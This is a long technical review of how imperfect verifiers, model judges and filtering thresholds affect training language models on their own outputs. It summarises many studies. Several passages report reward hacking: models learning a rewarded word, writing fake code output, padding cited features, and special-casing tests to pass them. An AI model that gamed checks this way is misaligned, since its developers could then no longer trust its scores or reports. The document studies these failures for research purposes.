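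One verifier was corrupted to produce false rejections at a 25% rate, and another to produce false acceptances at the same rate. With an uncorrupted verifier, 70% of the programs the model wrote during training were correct, compared with 63% with false acceptances and 61% with false rejections. False rejections also produced the strongest training signal, because they created differences within groups whose programs were all correct, but that signal pushed the model in the wrong direction. On held-out problems, the model trained with false rejections scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with false acceptances, but the margin of error is too wide to say which kind of error is worse. The results still show that a filter setting that suits fine-tuning may be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

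### How good are the tests themselves?

Zhou and colleagues count an APPS program as correct if it passes all the available tests. According to He and colleagues, 60% of programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. The figure may be lower for the introductory problems, but the "100% correct" set probably contained some wrong programs. Zhou and colleagues also scored the trained models with APPS tests, so a model that learned to write programs with bugs those tests miss would still get full marks. Stroebl and colleagues warn about this problem in general, since a benchmark can't reveal the weaknesses of a filter that uses the same tests.

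He and colleagues ran a small fine-tuning experiment, with less encouraging results. They also used Qwen3-4B, trained it on about 5,000 of its own programs and tested it on 105 problems. The original model solved 38.5% of them on the first attempt. After training on programs that passed their demanding tests, it solved 36.0%, compared with 34.0% after training on programs that failed and 32.8% after training on a random selection. Filtering made the training less harmful, but the model still solved fewer problems on the first attempt than it had before training. The share solved within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 60.0%. With so few problems, the differences between the sets are uncertain, but the experiment shows that a precise filter doesn't guarantee that training on the programs it accepts will improve a model.

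### When a model judges its own answers

Without tests or an answer key, the company might have the model judge its own rewrites. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of a judge as verifier gain, which is the filter's precision minus the share of answers that were right before filtering. In the Bayes example, the lenient filter gains 49 percentage points when 20% of candidates are good and 14 when 2% are.

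Lu and colleagues measured how much 37 models gained from having their answers judged on nine kinds of task. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. The more closely a judge's own answers resembled those it was judging, the more wrong ones it accepted. Stronger models were no better at improving their own answers, possibly because newer models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for a second check to find. Verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. A Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. The study tested only choosing among answers, without any training.

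*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how lenient models can be when judging their own answers. Two models judged their answers to olympiad mathematics problems and caught only 13% and 9% of the wrong ones. About 45% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Their rejections were far more reliable, since at least 96% of the rejected answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the rejections in their reinforcement-learning method. Supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers relies instead on the less reliable acceptances.

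The obvious way to make such a judge stricter is to ask it several times and require more of the votes to agree. Qi, Baby and colleagues tried this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if the share of "correct" votes reached a threshold, and as wrong if the share of "incorrect" votes reached the same threshold. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the answers it had judged right over those it had judged wrong.

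| Accuracy | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Threshold 0.6 | 5.6% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 6.5% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 39.7% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers used as the judge | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

Raising the threshold made the 4-billion-parameter judge more accurate, but it didn't steadily improve the trained model. For the two larger models, 0.6 worked best, and at 0.8 the largest model lost its entire gain. Qi and colleagues found that very high thresholds left too little training data. The smallest model improved only at 0.8, probably because its judgments were so poor that lower thresholds mostly added errors. The best threshold also changed in later rounds of training, and many of the differences were small enough to be noise.

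As a judge with a threshold of 0.6, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of 50 correct answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so t/f was only 1.2. The model initially got about 62% of the easy training puzzles right, and a filter that weak would raise the share of correct answers among those accepted to only about 67%. The model still improved a good deal, perhaps partly because this kind of training also uses the rejected answers. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, which raised t/f to 3.4.

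More rounds narrowed the gap with training on correct answers but didn't close it. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8% when it trained on easy puzzles first and harder ones second, compared with 53.3% on the same schedule with correct answers. Only the 12-billion-parameter model nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8% by criticising and revising its answers, compared with 53.6% with correct answers. For that model, better candidate answers helped more than any voting threshold.

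Repeated votes also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight different judge models. On mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so precision didn't improve. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine votes reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

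### Tone, honesty and written principles

Most of this evidence comes from programs and puzzles, where an answer is right or wrong. The company's judge has to decide whether a rewrite is tactful, honest and faithful to a list of principles. Bayes' rule applies to those verdicts too, as long as the company can say what counts as good. It is less clear whether Zhou and colleagues' results on training would also hold for them.

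The company's judge would probably be less precise than a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that one language model wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect mathematics answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If 20% of the rewrites were good, a judge with those error rates would have a precision of 38%. The review also describes a stricter reward model that wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With the same share of good rewrites, its error rates would give a precision of 88%.

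Human labels show the same tradeoff for written criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared automatic judges' decisions with human decisions on whether an AI agent's work met each item on a list. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, one judge made 78 fewer false acceptances and 44 more false rejections per run. Another made 27 fewer false acceptances but 238 more false rejections. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could miss these differences.

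The proportional rule is less likely to carry over. It assumes a falsely accepted example is worth roughly nothing, but a slightly too blunt rewrite may still be useful, just as the model learned something from programs that passed most of the tests. Other false acceptances could harm the model. Wrong programs can fail in many unrelated ways, so the model may not learn any one mistake from them. But if a judge keeps accepting rewrites because they contain a comforting stock phrase, those examples share the same flaw, and the model will learn the phrase. A 10% rate of false acceptances could then do much more damage than the programming results suggest.

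Zhou and colleagues give an example of how easily a judge of style can go wrong. The official judge for their game task scores the running game on several qualities, including its art. Replacing plain coloured shapes with randomly chosen pictures raised the art score to 1.8 times its original level, although the game itself hadn't changed. They avoided this problem by filtering on whether the game launched, but that test doesn't check whether the game is good or even whether it matches the brief.

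In their results, the number of projects that both launched and did what the brief asked rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over three rounds. A judge that played no part in training made this count, so the gains were real. But the number that launched rose much faster, from 8.8 to 42.2 per 100, so the share of launched projects that fulfilled the brief fell from 57% to 34%. An exact test for something like "explains its refusal" could similarly lead the company's model to explain many more refusals without explaining them much better.

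Qi and colleagues also saw smaller gains on material that is harder to check. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included proofs and open-ended science questions, its scores on four mathematics tests changed by between −0.2 and +2.9 points, compared with a gain of almost 10 points on the logic puzzles. They suspect that the model couldn't reliably judge open-ended answers, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of changing the subject matter. The model also already scored highly on some of the tests, which may have limited its gains.

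Only some of the company's principles can be checked. A simple program could detect a banned phrase, and a judge could probably tell whether a refusal gives a reason. Honesty is harder because checking it requires knowing whether a claim is true, as with the factual questions on which Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains. For such principles, a judge from a different model family is better than the model that wrote the rewrites. Requiring more votes from the same judge is unlikely to make up for gaps in its knowledge.

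## What a strict filter throws away

Even if the company's judge never accepted a bad rewrite, making it stricter could produce a worse model, because a stricter judge also rejects good rewrites. The training set shrinks and is left with mostly easy prompts, since the judge clearly approves few rewrites for hard prompts where two principles conflict. The set may also lose variety, for instance if the judge approves only one way of explaining a refusal.

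Tightening a filter usually causes all three losses at once. Most of the experiments below use training sets of equal size, which rules out the loss of volume but not the other two.

### Fewer examples

Losing examples doesn't always hurt. *MM-DataLoop* (2026), which trains models on images and text, removed 9,967 science questions that a verifier had flagged, and the average score rose from 62.46 to 62.95. But removing the same number of questions at random raised it to 62.74 on average, so more than half of the gain came from simply having fewer of these questions. The remaining 0.21 points are less than the typical variation between the random deletions, so the filter's choice of questions may have contributed nothing.

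A strict filter can leave too little data when the pool is small. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on its own solutions to questions without an answer key. The model checked each solution by guessing the question from it and comparing the guess with the real question, by looking for errors, and by judging whether the solution was complete and correct. It ran each check up to five times, and a solution entered the training set only if it passed every time. The table gives the average gain over the original model, in percentage points, on two tests per subject.

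| Solutions per question | Times each check ran | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

In mathematics and science, the strictest filter did worse than no filter when the model wrote one solution per question, but did best of the settings shown when it wrote eight. Lee and Liang explain that a strict filter needs a large pool to leave enough solutions. The programming results don't fit this explanation well. Programming had the fewest questions, about 9,000 compared with 53,000 in mathematics, yet the strictest filter did almost as well with one solution per question as with eight. The pattern is also uneven at four solutions per question, where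 running each check three times beat running it five times in mathematics and science. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences are probably noise.

### Hard problems and wrong tests

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studied the other losses by keeping the number of filtered examples at 70,000. By default, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programming problems, solutions and tests. The trained model was Command 7B, a smaller model from Cohere, so it wasn't trained on its own outputs. Every training set also included the same number of public competition-style examples and a few unrelated tasks. The researchers measured how often the trained model solved problems from six benchmarks on its first attempt, and averaged the results over three training runs.

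The first experiment varied how many tests a solution had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Requiring more tests also left a smaller share of hard problems, as rated by another model.

The study compared two training sets of equal size, both with 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had the reverse. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher on average, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests. That difference was larger than the effect of any filter change in the study.

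They also kept the tests fixed and varied the share of them that a solution had to pass, from 10% to 100%. In most programming languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results, and requiring solutions to pass every test gave worse results.

Wrong tests could cause this. Suppose a model writes 10 tests for each problem, and the expected result is wrong in 2% of the tests for easy problems and 20% of those for hard ones. A correct program fails every wrong test, so a filter that requires a perfect score discards all the correct programs for any problem with even one wrong test.

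| Type of problem | Correct programs can pass all 10 tests | Correct programs can pass at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% of problems | Nearly 100% |
| Hard | 11% of problems | 88% |

If the two types were equally common at first, hard problems would make up 12% of those that pass the strict filter and 47% of those that pass the looser one.

The looser filter also accepts more wrong programs, especially when the tests are easy to pass. If a wrong program has a 30% chance of passing each test, independently, requiring it to pass at least 7 of 10 tests instead of all 10 raises its chance of being accepted from almost zero to 1%. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of being accepted rises from 11% to 88%.

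Gureja and colleagues found the same dependence on test quality. They had DeepSeek-V3 write tests in three ways. It wrote minimal tests from the problem description alone. For structured tests, they also gave it a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and it targeted cases those tests had missed. For contrastive tests, they gave it several solutions, and it had to write tests that at least one of them failed. When they kept only solutions that passed every test, the model trained with structured tests scored 3 points higher than the one trained with minimal tests, and contrastive tests added another point.

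Lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% changed the models' scores only slightly on LBPP, a difficult set of programming problems. The score fell by 0.5 points with minimal tests, rose by 1 point with structured tests, and rose by less than 1 point with contrastive tests. The kind of test therefore mattered more than the threshold.

### How often filters reject good answers

Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review 300 Python solutions, 100 of which had failed their minimal tests. Of those that failed, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Only 21% of the model-written tests were both correct and complete, while 54% were correct but missed some cases. The model's tests and the experts' tests agreed on which solutions were right only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Passing the junior experts' tests doesn't prove a program is correct, but senior experts reviewed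 those tests and mostly agreed with the results.

These are the same minimal tests for which a lower threshold made training worse. Both findings can be true because many rejected programs were good, but the share of tests passed was a poor guide to which ones. The company would have a similar problem if its judge rejected many good rewrites for arbitrary reasons. Accepting slightly lower marks would recover some of them but also let in bad ones.

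A strict filter can reject correct mathematics answers even when it has an answer key. *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The checker had usually rejected these because their formatting, notation or language differed from the key's.

Checkers that models write for each task can be worse. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote such checkers, which rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. One task involved closing a credit card account. The checker's list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model that wrote the checker had tested it on a solution without that lookup, and even that test never passed.

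The errors also varied by task type. Averaged over the models, checkers accepted 79% of valid solutions to tasks that only required the right function calls. They accepted 40% when the task was to change code and 28% when the checker had to inspect the state of a simulated environment. A training set filtered this way would contain too few examples of the last two types. Judges that read the answer also do worse on difficult material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items.

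Correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues took about 41,000 problems that each had a passing and a failing solution, and trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. But the "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones only 5%, so the result supports having a filter but can't show whether the threshold should be 70% or 100%.

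### When verification made no difference

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from any level of strictness when training coding agents, which are models that edit software over many steps. Here too the examples came from another model, GLM-4.5-Air, and were used to train Qwen 3-32B.

The researchers told GLM-4.5-Air that there was a certain kind of bug near a randomly chosen function and let it change the code. The model then described its change and, in a second attempt, tried to reproduce it from the description alone. The filter ran no tests and measured only how many of the lines changed in the first attempt also appeared in the second. The strictest setting required all of them to match, and the loosest had no requirement.

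Shen and colleagues measured quality on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where tests determine whether the agent solved each one. With up to 7,400 training examples, all the settings performed similarly. Unverified examples from the first attempt did about as well as those from the second, even though the tasks were quite different.

This is weaker evidence against strict filtering than it seems. The final comparison used three runs at each of four thresholds, and its p-value of 0.066 was close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. By the paper's estimate, three runs can't reliably detect differences smaller than 2 to 3 points. The gains Gureja and colleagues found from adjusting the threshold on LBPP were smaller than that.

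The filter also measured agreement between two attempts by the same model, and nobody had tested whether the first was right. Across 1,036 evaluation runs on SWE-bench Verified, Shen and colleagues found that agents whose changes overlapped more with the reference solutions also solved more issues. But this is a relationship between averages, and the reference solutions were known to work. A second attempt can solve the problem by changing different lines of code, or it can repeat a bad change from the first.

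Shen and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt can still teach useful skills, such as finding the relevant file and turning an intention into an edit. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this idea for reasoning problems. Model graders rated most of the intermediate reasoning as sound even when the final answer was wrong. With the total number of examples held fixed, training on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions gave a score of 43.7 on general reasoning, compared with 43.4 when more distinct correct solutions replaced the wrong ones.

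Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, saw clear harm from wrong programs, perhaps because of the length of the examples. A single bug can spoil a short program, while most of the many steps in a record of an agent's work can be good even if the last one fails. No experiment has compared the two directly. If length is the reason, the company's rewrites are probably somewhere in between, since a rewrite with one dishonest sentence may still explain its refusal well.

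The study also tested filters based on length. Discarding examples that changed more than 40 lines cut the training set from 7,400 to 5,364 and lowered the score only from 43.9% to 43.7%. However, a rule that keeps only records short enough for the model to read in full may exclude useful ones. Training on records that ran slightly over the limit, with the end cut off, gave a score of 43.0%, compared with 40.6% for records that fitted. Shen and colleagues suspect that the longer records came from harder tasks.

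### One answer per question

When a filter accepts several answers to the same question, the developer has to decide whether to keep them all. Lee and Liang compared the two options for mathematics, with eight solutions per question and the filter at its strictest setting. Keeping only the first accepted solution raised the average test score by 8.4 points, while keeping every accepted solution raised it by 4.9. Most of this gap came from one of the two contests they used for testing. On the other, keeping one solution scored 46.0 and keeping all of them scored 45.0. Keeping one solution also did better on average across four other tests.

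Possible causes include repetitive data, weaker solutions among the extra ones, and too much weight on easy questions. If the filter accepts seven of eight solutions to an easy question and one of eight to a hard question, keeping them all gives the easy question seven times the influence. Keeping one solution per question gives both equal influence, although questions with no accepted solution are still missing.

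Gureja and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained models on the same problems with one, two or five solutions each, and both of the larger sets gave better models. But every problem had the same number of solutions, so the extra data didn't favour easy problems. Several models had written the solutions, which probably made them more varied than eight attempts by one model. The larger sets also contained more examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

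The evidence that variety itself matters is mixed. *SPARQ* (2025) selected model-written problems by quality, by the range of skills they required, or by both. Selecting for both worked best at nearly every training-set size, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) found no such benefit. On one dataset, selecting by difficulty gave a score of 46.4, and also excluding some topics lowered it to 44.4. Both studies tested variety among problems, but the company's prompts are fixed. It is more likely to lose variety in the wording and approach of its rewrites, which neither study tested.

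### Discarding what the model already knows

A filter can also be strict about difficulty, discarding questions that are too easy to teach the model anything. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) combined this with a check on answers. A small model, Gemma 4 E2B, received only topic names and wrote its own questions, reasoning and answers.

The first filter had the model solve each question again without seeing its earlier answer, then solve a paraphrased version. The filter kept the question only if all the answers matched. The second filter discarded a question if the current model attempted it several times and gave the expected answer every time. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

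| Training data | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.5% |
| All generated questions | 42.7% |
| Questions with consistent answers | 45.4% |
| The same, without those the model already solves | 47.7% |

Removing questions the model could already solve helped almost as much as checking the answers. More data wasn't always better. The final score rose from 43.8% with 57 questions per round to 47.7% with 285, but fell to 46.9% with 570.

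These gains may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Sick and colleagues gave the generated answer and reasoning to a second copy of the model, then trained the first copy, which was given only the question, to match the second copy's token probabilities. The second copy could partly ignore a bad answer. When they turned both filters off and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the score fell by only 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 under supervised fine-tuning.

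That difference matters because dropping easy questions can make the remaining answers less accurate. If 90% of the answers are right and the second filter removes half of the questions, all answered correctly, only 80% of the remaining answers are right. A company using supervised fine-tuning would therefore need a more precise filter for the questions it kept.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also selected for difficulty, in a project that cut 59,000 questions to 1,000. It dropped questions that either of two existing models could solve and spread the rest across subjects. Selecting on quality, difficulty or variety alone gave a worse training set than combining all three. The project knowingly kept some wrong solutions because the aim was to teach the model the process of reasoning.

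### Why rejecting good answers can be cheap or costly

Zhou and colleagues found that false rejections did almost no harm, but they spread those rejections evenly across problems. Real filters can remove every good answer to a problem, most often when the problem is hard or its tests are wrong. This difference may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the evidence that strict filters discard too much.

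Other results suggest that one good answer can usually replace another. Gureja and colleagues used two language models as judges instead of tests, and the resulting training sets worked about as well as those chosen by structured tests, even though only about a third of the selected solutions were the same.

Losing hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' strict filter also lost many problems, and training on the programs it kept still worked best. After eight attempts at each of 1,500 problems, only 527 had a program that passed every test. Training on those programs also raised the score by 3.4 points on 96 test problems the original model had never solved.

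The effect of loosening a filter probably depends on whether the rejected answers include good ones. Zhou and colleagues used tests that came with the problems. If those tests were mostly right, the model had failed to write a correct program for the other 973 problems, and a looser filter could only have added wrong ones. In the study by Gureja and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 probably wrote correct programs for many hard problems, but its own faulty tests rejected them, so a looser filter could recover good examples.

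Experiments support several parts of this explanation. False rejections did little harm when they were evenly spread and there were plenty of attempts. Requiring more model-written tests removed more hard problems, and a training set with more hard problems gave a better model. The human review confirmed that the tests often rejected programs that experts' tests accepted.

The link between these findings is still an inference. Gureja and colleagues didn't hold difficulty constant when they changed the number of tests or the threshold, so something other than the loss of hard problems may have lowered the scores. The size of the effect is at least plausible. If the 6-point gain from doubling the share of hard problems scales proportionally, a filter that cut that share by 5 percentage points would lower scores by about 1.5 points. The two studies also differ in the models they trained, the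 source of the solutions and the size of the training sets, and any of these could contribute to the conflict.

A direct test would train on two filtered sets of equal size. Both filters would reject the same number of correct answers, but one would reject them evenly across all problems and the other would concentrate on the hard ones. None of these studies ran this test. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier rejected every answer written in English, however good. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so a very high rate of false rejections only delayed its progress. But the paper points out that if a verifier rejected everything in one subject, the model would have nothing to learn from in that subject. Fine-tuning on filtered answers would have the same problem, since the training set would contain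 no answers on that subject.

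## What training does with the survivors, once and over several rounds

If 1,000 of the 10,000 rewrites the company picked are bad, how much harm they do depends largely on whether they have anything in common.

Unrelated mistakes give the model little to generalize from, but it can pick up a mistake that many examples share. If all 1,000 bad rewrites in a training set of 10,000 contain the same comforting phrase, a model that learned the set perfectly would use the phrase about 10% of the time. If those 1,000 are also the only answers to medical prompts, the filter's precision is still 90%, but the model would use the phrase almost every time someone asked about medicine.

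### Scattered errors and shared errors

Much of the evidence on this difference comes from reinforcement learning, where the verifier's verdicts determine which outputs become more or less likely. To test scattered errors, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem. With a set probability, the researchers swapped passes and failures in all of the group's test results. They made a new random draw each time a problem came up.

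When the training data had no errors, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the average by less than 1 percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about 2. Scores dropped substantially at 40%. The margins of error are wide, so the real loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

The model tolerated so many errors because a reversed group pushes it in exactly the opposite direction to a correct one. At a 20% error rate, correct pushes outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the average push keeps its direction and 60% of its strength.

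Errors with a different structure lowered the peak score more at the same error rate. The peak score was 0.900 without errors. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854. But Plesner and colleagues ran the version with individual test results only twice.

They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the programs that really passed, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted actually failed. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of how many errors a judge made from the effect of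 which errors it made.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models on sums of several decimal numbers and added chosen patterns of errors to an exact checker. With no errors added, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result.

In other runs, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below the error-free result. When it was "python", they learned to write code they couldn't run, followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

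Further runs with three-word phrases suggested an explanation. Rewarding a phrase did the most damage when the phrase was already common and tended to come with wrong answers. Rewarding common phrases that came with right answers usually led to a plateau, while rare phrases that came with wrong answers tended to die out.

The checkers' initial error rates predicted the results poorly. One checker accepted answers within a certain margin above or below the correct one. Another accepted answers within that margin on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first. It still led to worse results because it trained the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

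These results carry over only partly to fine-tuning, where good examples can dilute a bad one but not cancel it. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the benefit of training fell roughly in proportion to the share of wrong programs. But one round of filtering can't amplify an error as much as reinforcement learning can. Best-of-16 makes an output at most 16 times as probable, so a flaw found in one rewrite out of 10,000 will still be rare among the selected rewrites.

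Shared errors can be hard to notice. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, and one verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. Late in training, the model cited eight features in an explanation where three determined the decision. The verifier couldn't detect this padding, and the explanations' word counts looked normal. A company that monitored only the length of its rewrites would miss this kind of error.

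### Good answers that teach a bad habit

Training a model on its own filtered outputs can teach it a bad habit even if the filter never accepts a bad answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as cheating. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled 10 attempts per problem and kept only honest programs, using a judge model and manual checks to remove the rest.

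Researchers fine-tuned the model on honest answers it had given when instructed to cheat, but left that instruction out of the training prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, it cheated less.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each program, which the filter did not check. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

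The dataset had just 146 examples. Training on it made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, though, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in.

The company's method has the same structure. The model writes its rewrites with the principles in its context, then trains on them without the principles, so that it learns to follow them unprompted. Other parts of the rewriting instructions could also have a lasting effect. If they mention that a preference model will score the result, the model may learn to write for the scorer. Better instructions might fix that, but a stricter cut-off wouldn't.

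### Training on the best of n

Fine-tuning on selected outputs doesn't reproduce the selection exactly. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) studied how to train a model to write in one attempt what best-of-n would have chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners heavily penalizes a model for giving any winner a very low probability, but penalizes it much less for also writing answers that would have lost. The trained model therefore tends to cover all the winners and still produce some of the losers.

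A summarization experiment compared fine-tuning only on best-of-8 winners with training that also penalized likely losers. The reward model ranked the combined method's summaries higher. A model fine-tuned on best-of-16 winners may therefore behave as if the winners had been chosen from fewer than 16 samples.

The experiment doesn't show which n gives the best trained model, because the reward model that ranked the candidates also graded the results. To find out, a developer would need to train a separate model at each n and have an independent judge compare them.

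Sessa and colleagues also showed that best-of-n, when no two outputs tie, gives the same distribution as an ideal form of reinforcement learning. The reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile, and the KL divergence penalty has a weight of 1/(n − 1). Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises this reward by 0.69, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it by only 0.11. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to seek exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit than standard reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't help if the preference model gave its highest scores to exploits.

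### How mild selection adds up

After training, the company can generate rewrites with the new model and filter those too. Suppose it keeps the best of 4 in each round, uses the same preference model throughout, and trains a model that reproduces the winners perfectly. A first-round winner falls below percentile u of the original ranking only if all four candidates do, which has probability u^4. A second-round winner falls below it only if four first-round winners do, which has probability (u^4)^4 = u^16. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore exactly as strict as one round of best-of-16. In general, M rounds of best-of-n are as strict as one round of best-of-n^M.

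Strong selection takes far fewer rewrites when it is spread over several rounds. A single round of best-of-1,024 takes 1,024 rewrites per prompt, but ten rounds of best-of-2 reach the same strictness with only 20. The company can therefore select too hard without using much compute.

Consider again the preference model that gives its highest scores to a worthless 5% of rewrites. Best-of-4 was the best setting for a single round, but repeating it is disastrous:

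| Rounds of best-of-4 | Rewrites per prompt | Equivalent single round | KL (nats) | Exploits | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 12 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 96% | 0.04 |

Some developers train a fresh copy of the original model in each round, as Zelikman and colleagues did in *STaR*. If the latest model generates the training examples, they still reflect the filtering in earlier rounds, so starting from the original model doesn't undo its effects.

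The effect of real training can be milder than the table suggests, since a fine-tuned model still produces some of the kinds of output the filter rejected. It can also be worse, since the model may generalize from the accepted outputs and start writing exploits that the original model almost never produced.

With a cut-off, the total selection pressure depends on whether the company fixes the share it keeps or the score it requires. If it keeps the top quarter in each of three rounds, it ends up with the top 1/64 of what the original model could write, a KL divergence of 4.16 nats. If it instead keeps the first round's cut-off score, a model that learned perfectly would pass every time in the second round, and further rounds would add no pressure. If the company raised the required score gradually, the total pressure on such a model would depend only on the final score, not the number of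 steps.

### Refreshing the preference model

The usual remedy for growing errors is to collect comparisons between the current model's outputs and retrain the preference model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, using their formula for the gain in true quality, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is:

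d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing therefore adds βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The losses that α captures, such as the winner's curse, stay the same.

The estimate assumes that α and β don't change between rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough. For best-of-n, the distances don't add up even in theory. One round of best-of-4 covers a distance of 0.80, but three rounds cover 1.78 instead of 2.39. The formula gives the company a reason to refresh its preference model, but the company can't use it to predict how much quality will improve.

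*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared agents trained with a frozen reward model with agents whose reward model kept learning during training. The agents with the frozen model did much worse in three games. Even with updates, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

### What happens to variety

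Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the effect of repeated selection. They assume that a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's score, and that the next model trains only on the picks and learns their distribution perfectly. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 per round, or 148 over five rounds.

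They proved that the average of e^r increases in each round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

Here r* is the highest score the original model can reach, and Var is the variance across the current model's outputs. The guaranteed improvement is therefore larger when the model's outputs vary widely in score. Selection gradually removes this variation, and in the limit the model writes only outputs with the highest score.

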